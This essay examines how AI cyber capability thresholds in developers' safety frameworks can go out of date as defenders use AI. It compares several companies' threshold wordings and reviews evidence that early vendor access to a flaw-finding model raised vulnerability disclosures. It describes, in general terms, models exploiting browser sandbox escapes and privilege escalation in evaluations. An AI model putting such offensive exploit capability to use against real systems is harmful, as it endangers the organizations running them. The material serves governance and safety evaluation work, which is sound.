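# Keeping AI cyber thresholds current when defenders also use AI

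## Why a threshold tied to hardened targets can go out of date

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict a model. Several developers define their most serious cybersecurity thresholds by what a model can do to "hardened" or "well-protected" targets, meaning systems protected to a high standard. The published texts rarely specify the standard or its date. Defenders now use AI to find flaws, write fixes and run security operations, so what counts as hardened is changing, and faster in some places than others. A threshold based on last year's targets may therefore be wrong for this year's.

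### What crossing a threshold sets off

Developers write their own thresholds, in what many call frontier AI frameworks. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such arrangements are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds of six members of this industry body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A developer could base a threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on a direct estimate of risk, which is hard to make reliably. Most describe a capability instead, because evaluators can test for it and it tracks danger better than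 computing power does. The cyber capabilities they describe are mainly helping people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks and carrying out a whole attack with no human involved. Several developers also single out attacks on well-defended systems, but the Forum found little agreement on what counts as "best practice" or "state of the art" security.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. At Critical, the framework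 also calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

OpenAI first applied the Critical cyber level in 2026. In August, the company said it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached that level, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. By then, the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, and added monitoring that can stop unauthorized actions. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

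OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. A threshold that triggers too easily therefore takes useful tools away from defenders, while one that fails to trigger can put a capable attack tool on sale to the public.

### What makes a target hard

Nearly all software contains flaws, and some let an outsider read, change or control things that should be out of reach. An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses such a flaw to gain access or control. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the vendor has a fix. Once someone makes the flaw public, it becomes a known flaw and usually receives a CVE, a standard public identifier. The CVE Program's *Terminology* ties each identifier to one specific vulnerability, so that vendors, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same one. The vendor's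 fix, called a patch, protects only the machines that have it installed. A known flaw on an unpatched machine is therefore about as useful to an attacker as a zero-day, and it usually costs far less to obtain.

A hardened target has few flaws to begin with, and its owner installs patches quickly. Each user or program can reach only what it needs, so a single exploit gives an attacker little access. The target also has people and tools that can detect and remove intruders.

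OpenAI's tests of Astra illustrate how limited rights add to an attacker's work. Specialists set the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra had to find previously unknown flaws and escape the sandbox, which keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer, before it could run commands on the machine itself. In the operating system, it had to combine several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to root, the account with full control.

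One way to measure a target's hardness is by the time, money and skill that an attacker with given tools needs to break into it. The idea is older than AI. Security specialists speak of a "work factor", which the IADC Lexicon's *Work Factor*, adapting a US government glossary, defines as the effort or time an adversary "with specified expertise and resources" needs to overcome a protection. Defenders can raise the work factor. For example, NICCS's *Explore Terms*, a glossary from the US government's cybersecurity training initiative, describes "moving target defense" as constantly changing what an attacker sees in order to increase it.

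The qualification about expertise and resources matters because how long a target holds out depends partly on the attacker's skill and tools. A safe that lasts fifteen minutes against a crowbar may last only two against a power drill.

OpenAI's measurements show the effect in software. The company tested Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra got the targeted program to run code of its choosing far more often, and it produced much less text in doing so. An attacker with Astra would therefore find the same flaws easier to exploit. These are a company's figures for its own product, and they are for Astra with the wider access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders, not the version that ordinary customers use.

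So a target can become better defended and still be easier to break into than before. Suppose a skilled team needs 60 days to break into a network, and a new model cuts that to 6. The network's owner then uses the same model to find and remove the easiest flaws, which raises the time to 15 days. Breaking in now takes an attacker with the model two and a half times as long as it did before the fixes, but only a quarter as long as it took before the model. Whether the target has become harder therefore depends on which attacker is meant.

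There is also no agreed way to measure AI cyber capabilities against a threshold. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation by the US scientific academies, found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI-enabled cyber capabilities or tracking how they change.

### How defenders use AI

Defensive work usually begins with the search for flaws. A model can read source code, pick out possible flaws and try to build exploits to check which ones are real. Attackers use nearly the same method at this stage. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said that by November 2026 its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. OpenAI said they had also used the model to help build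 working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and that 588 of those flaws were new.

The flaws then have to be fixed. A model can draft the patches too, and OpenAI sent the Linux maintainers, the programmers responsible for that code, 304 critical findings with proposed patches. A maintainer still has to check that each patch fixes the flaw and breaks nothing else. Then the vendor has to release it, and every user has to install it. Mozilla had begun releasing its Firefox fixes when CNA reported the figures, which cover flaws found and patches offered but not how many machines have been repaired.

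Models can also help defend systems while they are running. Monitoring software often raises more alerts than a security team can examine, and a model can collect the records relevant to each alert, dismiss obvious false alarms and rank the rest. When an alert turns out to be a real intrusion, the defenders must work out what the intruder reached, cut off the stolen accounts, isolate the affected machines and restore service. Models can help with each of these tasks by tracing the intruder's path through the logs or drafting the next steps.

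These last stages are harder to speed up than the search for flaws. The National Academies note that validating alerts, coordinating a response and deploying patches require several teams to work together, and that a careless change can cause damage. An attacker needs only one way in and can use software to try thousands. The National Academies therefore expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, but think that with sustained investment it could eventually leave defenders in a stronger position than before.

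OpenAI is more optimistic about the present. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders a real though possibly temporary advantage. OpenAI sells the tools, which is a reason for caution. Still, the two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because OpenAI's argument depends on defenders getting strong models before those models become widely available and having the staff to act on what they find. An organization that meets both conditions, as OpenAI does, may well be gaining an advantage over attackers. Brockman says in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI uses its own models to help secure its code, and in November 2026 the company announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside security firm, would use those models to attack its defences. Few other organizations can do anything similar.

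### How a threshold goes stale

A threshold goes stale when its targets change, so that whether a model crosses it no longer reflects the risk it was meant to mark. This depends largely on the reference point, which is the set of targets and the date against which a developer judges the model. A rolling reference uses current targets, while a fixed-date reference uses the targets as they were on a stated date.

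#### A rolling reference rises with the best defenders

Suppose that in spring a model can break into a fully patched browser, and the developer restricts it. Over the summer the browser's vendor uses similar models to find and remove the flaws involved. By autumn the model fails against the current version, so under a rolling reference it no longer meets the threshold and the developer may release it without the restrictions. If it does, more people can get hold of a model that is as capable as it was in spring, while a hospital whose computers still run the spring version remains just as exposed.

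The Frontier Model Forum observes that a capability considered advanced today may later become common defensive practice. If nearly everyone has installed the fixes, loosening the restriction is correct. The problem comes from assuming that all systems are as well defended as the best ones, and undated wording such as "hardened" encourages that assumption.

#### A fixed-date reference sounds alarms about targets that have improved

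A threshold can go out of date if its targets stay fixed while real ones change. OpenAI uses dated baselines for other dangers. Its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and its thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research refer to 2024. The hardened targets in its cyber thresholds have no date. A dated baseline is useful because it stops a developer from comparing each new model only with the one before and concluding every time that little has changed.

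For cyber targets, though, a fixed reference date becomes less relevant over time. If the reference is the browsers and operating systems of early 2025, a model could qualify as dangerous by exploiting flaws that vendors fixed and users patched long ago. More and more models would cross the threshold, and the developer would impose delays and refusals that hinder defenders while protecting few people. How many people they protect depends on how much software from early 2025 is still running, which varies greatly between organizations.

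#### A test keeps using software that is easier to break than what is in use

A developer can choose a good reference point and still misjudge a model's danger, because evaluators must test the model on specific software. If they keep the same software for a year or two, it will lack the fixes and protections that vendors have added since. High scores then reflect the age of the test more than the danger to current systems.

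Astra's evaluation included an older test, ExploitBench, that was no longer informative. It measures the ability to build exploits for known flaws, and the model scored 100%. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, and therefore built the newer V8 test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Contamination and old software are separate problems, but either can inflate a score. Replacing the test with recent material helps with both, though the new test will also go out of date.

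The Frontier Model Forum notes that test ranges, the simulated networks in which evaluators measure a model's attack ability, may also lack defenders. A model can then succeed in a range, even if its software is recent, using methods that a watchful security team would have spotted.

### The two questions

The mechanisms above are plausible, but they make a threshold go out of date only if defenders' use of AI changes the resources an attacker needs, and by enough to change the verdict on whether a model crosses the threshold. Flaw counts like those for Firefox and Linux are a start, but they don't show whether the repaired software withstands the next model or whether the repairs reach the systems people rely on.

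AI may also harden large organizations while small ones fall behind. The same model could then be a minor nuisance to a large software company and a serious danger to a town's water supply, and a threshold based on a single reference point would be wrong for one of them. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* says that many of the people who protect water, power, local government and financial systems work with limited staff and budgets on complex, ageing equipment. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, hospitals, school districts and municipalities often cannot operate the most advanced cyber models themselves, so OpenAI plans to reach them through intermediaries such as managed security providers, which handle other organizations' security for a fee. This route has its own risk because these firms work through remote management software.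 The security company Guardz, whose figures TechInformed cites, found that abuse of such software accounted for 26% of its detections, the largest campaign in its data.

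## Reading the published thresholds for the targets and dates they assume

To tell whether a threshold has gone stale, a reader first has to know which targets its authors had in mind. The published texts are short, often a single sentence, and four questions bring out most of what they leave open:

1. Which targets must the model be able to attack? A browser, a company network and a power station call for different tests.
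2. How well protected are they? "Hardened" could mean fully patched, or it could also mean watched around the clock by a security team.
3. As of what date? A system that counted as well protected in 2024 may not count as such today.
4. Do the defenders react? An evaluator can test a model on a network that nobody is watching, or on one where staff notice an intruder and cut off access.

Suppose a developer promises safeguards for any model that "can break into well-protected hospital networks". The promise specifies the targets and roughly how well they are protected, but it doesn't specify a date or describe the defenders. Two careful evaluators could then disagree about the same model because one tested it on an unmonitored copy of last year's network and the other tested it on a current network with security staff on duty.

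The Frontier Model Forum asks developers to state similar details at an earlier stage, when they work out how an attack might unfold. These details are the tools, skills and resources the attack requires and the vulnerabilities in scope. Little of this information appears in the thresholds.

### Which texts are current

The Forum's comparison records the wording of its six members as of January 2026. It covers only the thresholds on which the Forum saw consensus, so a company may have others. Two of the six companies have since replaced the documents on which the comparison was based.

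According to Anthropic's list of versions, version 2.2 of its policy was in force in January 2026, and the Forum's entry for the company describes a model able to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". A rewritten policy took effect in February. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which has no cyber threshold. Its thresholds cover producing known chemical and biological weapons, producing novel ones, AI systems that could carry out sabotage from a trusted position, and automated research and development.

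Meta published a second version of its framework in April 2026 under a new name, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Cybersecurity is still one of its three areas of catastrophic risk, alongside chemical and biological weapons and loss of control. Meta sets its thresholds by asking whether a model would substantially contribute to a threat scenario, meaning a described route to a catastrophe, and its scenarios distinguish high-skill from low-skill attackers. The Cyber 1 and Cyber 2 wordings in the Forum's list come from the first version, so anyone quoting them as current should check them against the new section on outcomes and thresholds. They are still useful examples because no other company on the list describes its targets in the same way.

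OpenAI's wording has lasted longer. On 7 August 2026 the company restated its April 2025 definition of Critical cyber capability unchanged in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way. OpenAI said it aimed to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, but its post did not propose defining hardened targets. In November the company was still using the Critical and High levels. It rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* (2026).

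The table below uses the wording the Forum recorded in January 2026 for Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Amazon, and anyone relying on it should look for a later edition. The table leaves out Microsoft's two lowest levels and Meta's Cyber 3, which concerns fraud and scams. "MFA" is multi-factor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity in some way besides a password.

| Threshold | Which targets | Protected to what standard | As of what date | Defenders reacting |
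|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Unnamed | "Reasonably hardened", or none if the model automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | None | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI Critical | Many real-world critical systems, or unnamed targets | "Hardened" | None | Not mentioned |
| Meta Cyber 1 (first version) | A corporate-scale environment | Best practice, for example fully patched and MFA-protected | None | Not mentioned |
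| Meta Cyber 2 (first version) | Popular software | Security best practices | "Current" | Yes: the model must act before they find and patch the flaw |
| Microsoft High | Unnamed, but including critical infrastructure | None | None | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft Critical | Unnamed | "Hardened" for expert attackers, none for low-skilled ones | None | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind Cyber uplift level 1 | Unnamed | None | None | Only through their effect on expected harm |
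| Amazon | Unnamed systems with "new, high-value vulnerabilities" | None | None, though the comparison is with public tools | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic (in force January 2026) | Unnamed | None | None | Partly: one example is intrusions that are hard to detect |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | No cyber threshold among those above | – | – | – |

The date column has the fewest entries, and none of the cyber thresholds includes a year. Meta's "current" refers to the software people are using when Meta judges the model, so the reference date changes with each assessment.

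Other documents sometimes fill a gap in a published threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, reuses the High and Critical wordings for its second and third tiers of cyber risk and adds examples. The second-tier examples include long, stealthy campaigns and avoiding discovery, and the third-tier examples include adapting to hardened defences. An evaluator working from those examples would need a target that someone is monitoring, whereas one working only from the Preparedness Framework could reasonably use an undefended test range. The legal document also sets a much lower minimum for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. The same phrase about hardened targets is therefore tied to two very different levels of harm.

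A developer's paraphrase of a threshold can also change whether a model appears to meet it. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model can produce working zero-day exploits in many "hardened real-world critical systems". When OpenAI explained Astra's rating in September, it referred instead to "many well-protected systems". One of the two products that specialists set Astra against was a hardened browser. A browser is certainly well protected, but whether it is a critical system is debatable. OpenAI also replaced "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which leaves room for a person to pick the target and set up the tools. The rating may well be right under either wording, but anyone deciding whether the next model belongs in the same class would want to know which one OpenAI applied.

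### Which wordings follow the defenders

Most of these thresholds fit one of five kinds. The relevant difference is whether the threshold rises as defenders improve, without anyone editing the text.

#### An undated state

"Hardened" and "reasonably hardened" don't specify a date. They most naturally mean well protected by today's standards, so the bar should rise as defenders improve. But they could also mean well protected by the standards of a fixed date, and in practice the bar rises only when evaluators replace the systems they test on. If evaluators keep the same systems for two years, they are using a fixed-date reference without having chosen one.

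A second word of this sort is "existing" in OpenAI's High threshold, which a model reaches by removing "existing bottlenecks" to scaling cyber operations. If that means the bottlenecks of April 2025, when OpenAI published the text, every later model that automates such operations qualifies. If it means the bottlenecks at the time of the assessment, a model that only matches what attackers can already get elsewhere does not qualify, because the bottleneck is already gone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, called the High wording vague and raised a different worry, that models might greatly strengthen human attackers before they automate anything.

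#### Named practices

Meta's Cyber 1 is more concrete. It describes automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale environment that follows best practice, with "fully patched" and "MFA-protected" as examples. An evaluator can check both, but only the patching requirement changes over time. A fully patched network in 2027 will contain every fix released since 2025, so if vendors use AI to find and repair more flaws, that part of the standard rises without any edit. The MFA requirement depends only on whether MFA is present, so a network that had it in 2025 still meets the requirement in 2027 even if attackers have become much better at getting around it.

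Neither example covers monitoring. A company that is already fully patched and protected by MFA becomes much harder to attack when it starts using AI to spot intruders within minutes. Only the general phrase "best practice" could cover this improvement, and only if people agree that such monitoring is now best practice.

The Frontier Model Forum found that there is currently limited consensus on best practice, and it suggests that the industry may need to agree on what "state of the art" security means. Frameworks also use different words for how much help a model gives, with "significant" in some and "meaningful" or "material" in others. The Forum warns that such subjective terms make comparisons between companies unreliable.

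The lack of consensus matters more as defences diverge. Suppose one firm installs patches within 30 days and requires MFA, while another also searches its own code with AI and keeps a response team on duty around the clock. Both can claim to follow best practice. A model might breach the first firm's network every time but never the second's, and evaluators could defend using either network as the best-practice target. The disagreement affects the evidence for a threshold as well as its wording, because the Forum's list of strong indicators includes an autonomous attack on "a hardened target".

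#### A race

A model crosses Meta's Cyber 2 threshold by finding critical zero-days in current, popular, well-secured software and exploiting them reliably "before defenders can find and patch them", so the result depends on the defenders' speed as well as the model's. A model that needs 5 days to find such a flaw and build an exploit crosses the threshold if the vendor would take 20 days to find and patch the flaw. If the vendor then runs similar models on its own code and cuts its time to 3 days, the same model no longer crosses the threshold, even though Meta hasn't changed the wording.

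This threshold changes even if nobody revises it, and it can become easier to meet. If models report flaws faster than maintainers can check and repair them, the vendor may take 30 days to patch a flaw instead of 3, and a model that used to be too slow to exploit the flaw before the patch will be fast enough.

It is hard to say when a flaw counts as patched. A vendor may release a patch on day 3 that a small company installs on day 90. A model that needs 5 days to develop an exploit is too late if "patch" means the vendor's release, but if it means installation, the model has 85 days to use the exploit against that company. Evaluators can time the model in a test, but they have to estimate how long defenders would take to find a flaw they haven't yet found.

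#### A comparison with public tools

Amazon asks whether a model gives a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work, material help beyond publicly available research or tools. The help must let the attacker discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.

This bar moves mainly with the tools that attackers can already get. Suppose finding and exploiting such a flaw takes the undergraduate 100 days with no AI, 50 days with today's public models, and 40 days with a new one. The new model saves 20% of the time compared with today's public models, which may not count as material, but 60% compared with no AI. If developers keep releasing models that each add a modest improvement, each one could stay below the threshold even though together they make the attack far easier.

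The threshold accounts for defenders' progress only indirectly. When vendors remove the easier flaws, the remaining high-value ones take longer to find, with or without the new model. The model's advantage may then grow or shrink, depending on how good it is at the harder cases, and the threshold's wording does not settle which.

#### Expected extra harm

Google DeepMind's threshold concerns help with high-impact cyberattacks that is sufficient for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the damage from successful attacks, weighted by how likely they are to succeed. In the simplest case, the extra harm from a model is

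extra harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × D

where N is the number of attempted attacks, p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with the model, and D is the damage from each success. Take 1,000 attempts a year at $5 million each. If the model raises the success rate from 2% to 6%, it adds 40 successful attacks and $200 million of damage. If defenders then improve, so that the rates fall to 1% and 4%, it adds 30 successful attacks and $150 million.

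In principle, this threshold tracks defenders better than any of the others, and it could also account for organizations that fall behind, since their losses belong in the sum. But the assessor must supply every number. A model might raise N as well as the success rate, by encouraging more people to try. The Forum classifies the Google DeepMind text as a capability threshold, but applying it requires much the same estimate as a direct risk threshold, which the Forum considers difficult to implement reliably.

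Microsoft's High level and Anthropic's January entry fit none of these kinds, because they describe the attack but not the target's condition. Anthropic's phrase "hard-to-detect" does set a standard that rises as defenders' monitoring improves, but it was only one example in a list.

### How OpenAI's wording changed between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's framework has used the word "hardened" from the start, though the text around it has changed. OpenAI (2023) published the first version as a beta that December, with four levels and a short rationale for each. A model could reach Medium by, for instance, saving operators more than half their time on key tasks, which included staying undetected and reacting to defences. At High, a model could produce proofs of concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carry out a whole operation involving such exploits from a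 detailed strategy.

OpenAI came closest to defining "hardened" in its rationale for High. It explained that high-value exploits are scarce and generally work against hardened platforms, and gave the example of a zero-click iOS exploit, which takes over an iPhone without the owner touching anything. It gave weaker abilities little weight because attackers could already buy the equivalent cheaply on exploit markets. This suggests a rough test that stays current, in which a target counts as hardened if working exploits for it are rare and expensive.

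OpenAI's April 2025 version keeps only the High and Critical thresholds and no longer includes the iPhone example or the remark about exploit markets alongside them. High now refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. Both phrases seem less demanding than the old text, although High now requires the model to remove bottlenecks to operating at scale.

In 2023, one way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level was to find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels "across all software projects". Taken literally, a single program the model could not break would keep it below that part of the threshold. The 2025 text replaced this phrase with "many hardened real-world critical systems", so defenders can now bring a model back below that part only by securing enough systems that it can no longer break "many" of them. OpenAI did not say how many that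 is. The other way to reach Critical, in which a model devises and carries out a novel attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal, stayed the same.

The revision probably made a difference to Astra, because OpenAI's tests on particular products could support a claim about many systems but could hardly have supported one about all software. However, the description of the danger in the 2025 text still refers to exploits "for all software".

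### Dated baselines in the same documents

OpenAI's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research include a date, which gives the speedup a fixed point of comparison. The High level is an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against "those researchers' 2024 baseline". One way to reach Critical is to make a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

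If AI tools have already halved the time to 10 weeks by 2027, the threshold as written will still be four weeks. If OpenAI had instead asked for a fivefold speed-up over practice at the time of assessment, the threshold would be two weeks, and the earlier halving would not count toward meeting it.

No cyber threshold has an equivalent of those 20 weeks. Before OpenAI tracks any category of risk, including cybersecurity, it asks whether the harm would be impossible with existing tools and no frontier AI, and it suggests tools "available as of 2021" for this comparison. The date helps decide whether a category belongs in the framework. OpenAI also uses the date in its High level for biology, but not in its cyber levels. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses a similar baseline, described in a footnote as a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

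These dates fix the baseline at either what people could do with earlier tools or how fast researchers once worked. That may be enough in biology, because the human body stays largely the same, although vaccines and surveillance do improve. In cybersecurity, the systems under attack change along with the tools. If a developer copied the biology wording into a cyber threshold and compared a model's help with the attack tools of 2021, the bar would stop rising with each new public model. But the threshold would still not specify whether the systems under attack were those of 2021 or of today.

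## Measuring how AI has changed the largest vendors' search for flaws

A rolling reference rises only if defenders make software harder to attack. The largest software vendors are the best place to look for that effect because they received the strongest models months before most of their customers, and their flaw disclosures are public and dated.

Until 2026 the main evidence came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organizers planted flaws in the code beforehand. DARPA reported that in the final, in August 2025, the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the planted flaws, roughly four in five, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and an average task cost about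 $152. The organizers could count the planted flaws that the systems missed, but nobody can do the same for Windows or Chrome, because the total number of flaws in them is unknown.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because of its ability to find and exploit flaws. The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organizations that build or maintain critical software. All were to use the model for defence, mainly to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million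 in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

IBM joined Project Glasswing in May. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it merged the programme into a wider one with three levels of access for vetted security teams.

Firms controlled from China or Russia could not join at any stage, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Independent researchers, who search other companies' software for flaws, often for a bounty on each valid report, also had no access at launch.

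### How Mosk measured the effect

These exclusions let researchers compare firms that had the model with firms that didn't. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses a dataset of 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026, of which 720 have no CVE and appear only in China's national database. The treated group is the twelve launch partners and IBM. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. The main estimate covers October 2025 to September 2026.

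Mosk's method, difference-in-differences, compares one group's growth with another's over the same months. Suppose a vendor with the model goes from 30 disclosures a month to 90, while a vendor without it goes from 10 to 15. Disclosures at the second vendor grew by half, so the first would probably have reached 45 without the model. It reached 90, so the estimated effect of the model is a doubling instead of a tripling.

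This works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the model. Mosk found no significant divergence between them in the months before the partners got access, and he found no effect when he reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier. Those checks make the assumption more believable, but they can't prove it.

### More disclosures, and repairs at the usual speed

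The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month on a base of 29. High-impact disclosures rose by about 150%. But Mosk counts a flaw as high-impact if its standard impact score is above the median for all CVEs, so up to half of all flaws qualify.

AI finds memory errors most easily, because they make a program crash and the model can confirm them automatically. But flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may see a file, rose about as much, so the rise was not limited to the flaws that are easiest for AI to find.

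The new disclosures also don't look like a backlog that vendors released all at once. The median time between a vendor reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. The number of published flaws found by vendors' own teams rose from about 4 per firm per month before access to about 32 afterwards.

Vendors did not become measurably slower at fixing what outsiders reported. Mosk's estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%, based on records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors and publishes an advisory once the vendor ships a fix. Linux distributions, which package other people's software for their users, also still took a median of one day to issue a fix. However, both measures leave out unpublished flaws. The Zero Day Initiative's dates don't cover reports still waiting for a fix, which are the ones that would show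 that a vendor is overloaded.

### How much of the rise belongs to Mythos

The 120% estimate depends heavily on the comparison group and the method. When Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Intel and Adobe, the extra rise was only about 40%, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. He had to stop that comparison in May, before the June expansion and the steepest growth, which probably explains some of the gap. Another method, which gives more weight to the biggest publishers, produces an estimate of about 210% relative to Chinese firms.

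The comparison with non-Chinese firms may also include some that had undisclosed access to the model. Mosk counts Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, as a firm without access at the launch, but the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes what Cloudflare had already found with Mythos Preview. Including such firms in the comparison would make the model's effect look smaller than it was.

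Some of the rise also began before Mythos. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a strong general model that Chinese firms also could not use. When Mosk allowed for a separate jump from that month, the rise he could tie to Mythos fell to about 63%, and a rise of about 57% was associated with Opus 4.6. The headline estimate is therefore better read as the effect of access to Anthropic's models in general, over months when OpenAI's models were also improving.

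Reports from outside researchers support the same conclusion. These researchers had no access to Mythos, yet their reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled, mostly from people who had not been credited with a flaw in 2024. The firms' own teams account for about a third of the total increase. The use of public models could explain much of the rest, as could the attention Glasswing brought to searching for flaws.

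Established researchers seem to have shifted from Glasswing firms' code to other vendors' code. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there per person than researchers with no such history. They also reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' code, and were no more likely to stop reporting altogether. The numbers per person are small, at about one fewer Glasswing flaw every two years for these specialists, and part of the decline may continue an earlier trend. If the shift is real, vendors without the model gained some scrutiny from researchers the model had displaced.

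The choice of Chinese firms also has drawbacks. They disclose far less than the Glasswing firms, about 0.6 flaws a month on average. Chinese rules make vendors report flaws to a ministry within two days and forbid researchers to share details with foreign organizations other than the vendor. These rules don't bias the comparison if they stay the same, and Mosk found no sign of a change. The share of Chinese firms' published flaws that came from independent bodies, which didn't need the vendor's cooperation, was 63% before the launch and 61% after it. Flaws that the authorities withheld entirely would not appear in any public data.

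### Whether attackers lost anything

Exploitation should fall if vendors are removing flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The share that attackers were already exploiting at disclosure, which Mosk calls zero-day exploitation, fell by about 70%.

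The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell mostly because the vendors published more flaws. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. If a vendor publishes 100 flaws and attackers use 2 of them, the share is 2%. If it then publishes 200 and attackers still use 2, the share falls to 1%, but the number of exploited flaws has not changed. The falling share is therefore not proof that the vendors' products became harder to attack.

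Mosk draws the same distinction and calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". In the main window, Chinese firms had only eight flaws that attackers exploited within three months, against 59 at the Glasswing firms. Security companies also tend to notice attacks on Chinese routers and cameras much later. His counts are large enough to show that attacks on the Glasswing firms did not double, but a smaller rise or fall could have gone undetected.

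The result eases the worry that publishing more flaws, which tells attackers about them, would lead to more attacks. Public exploit code for the Glasswing firms' flaws grew by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but Mosk could not detect attackers using the additional flaws. He suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws.

It is also early to expect a fall. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The Glasswing firms see only about four a month, so even a large reduction would be hard to distinguish from chance within six months.

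### Counts from Anthropic and Epoch AI

Anthropic's own figures are much larger. In its May update, Anthropic said about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. By October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities for April to July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that only 33 organizations supplied the data and that vendors had released just over 9,300 patches. Extrapolating from a small survey, Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

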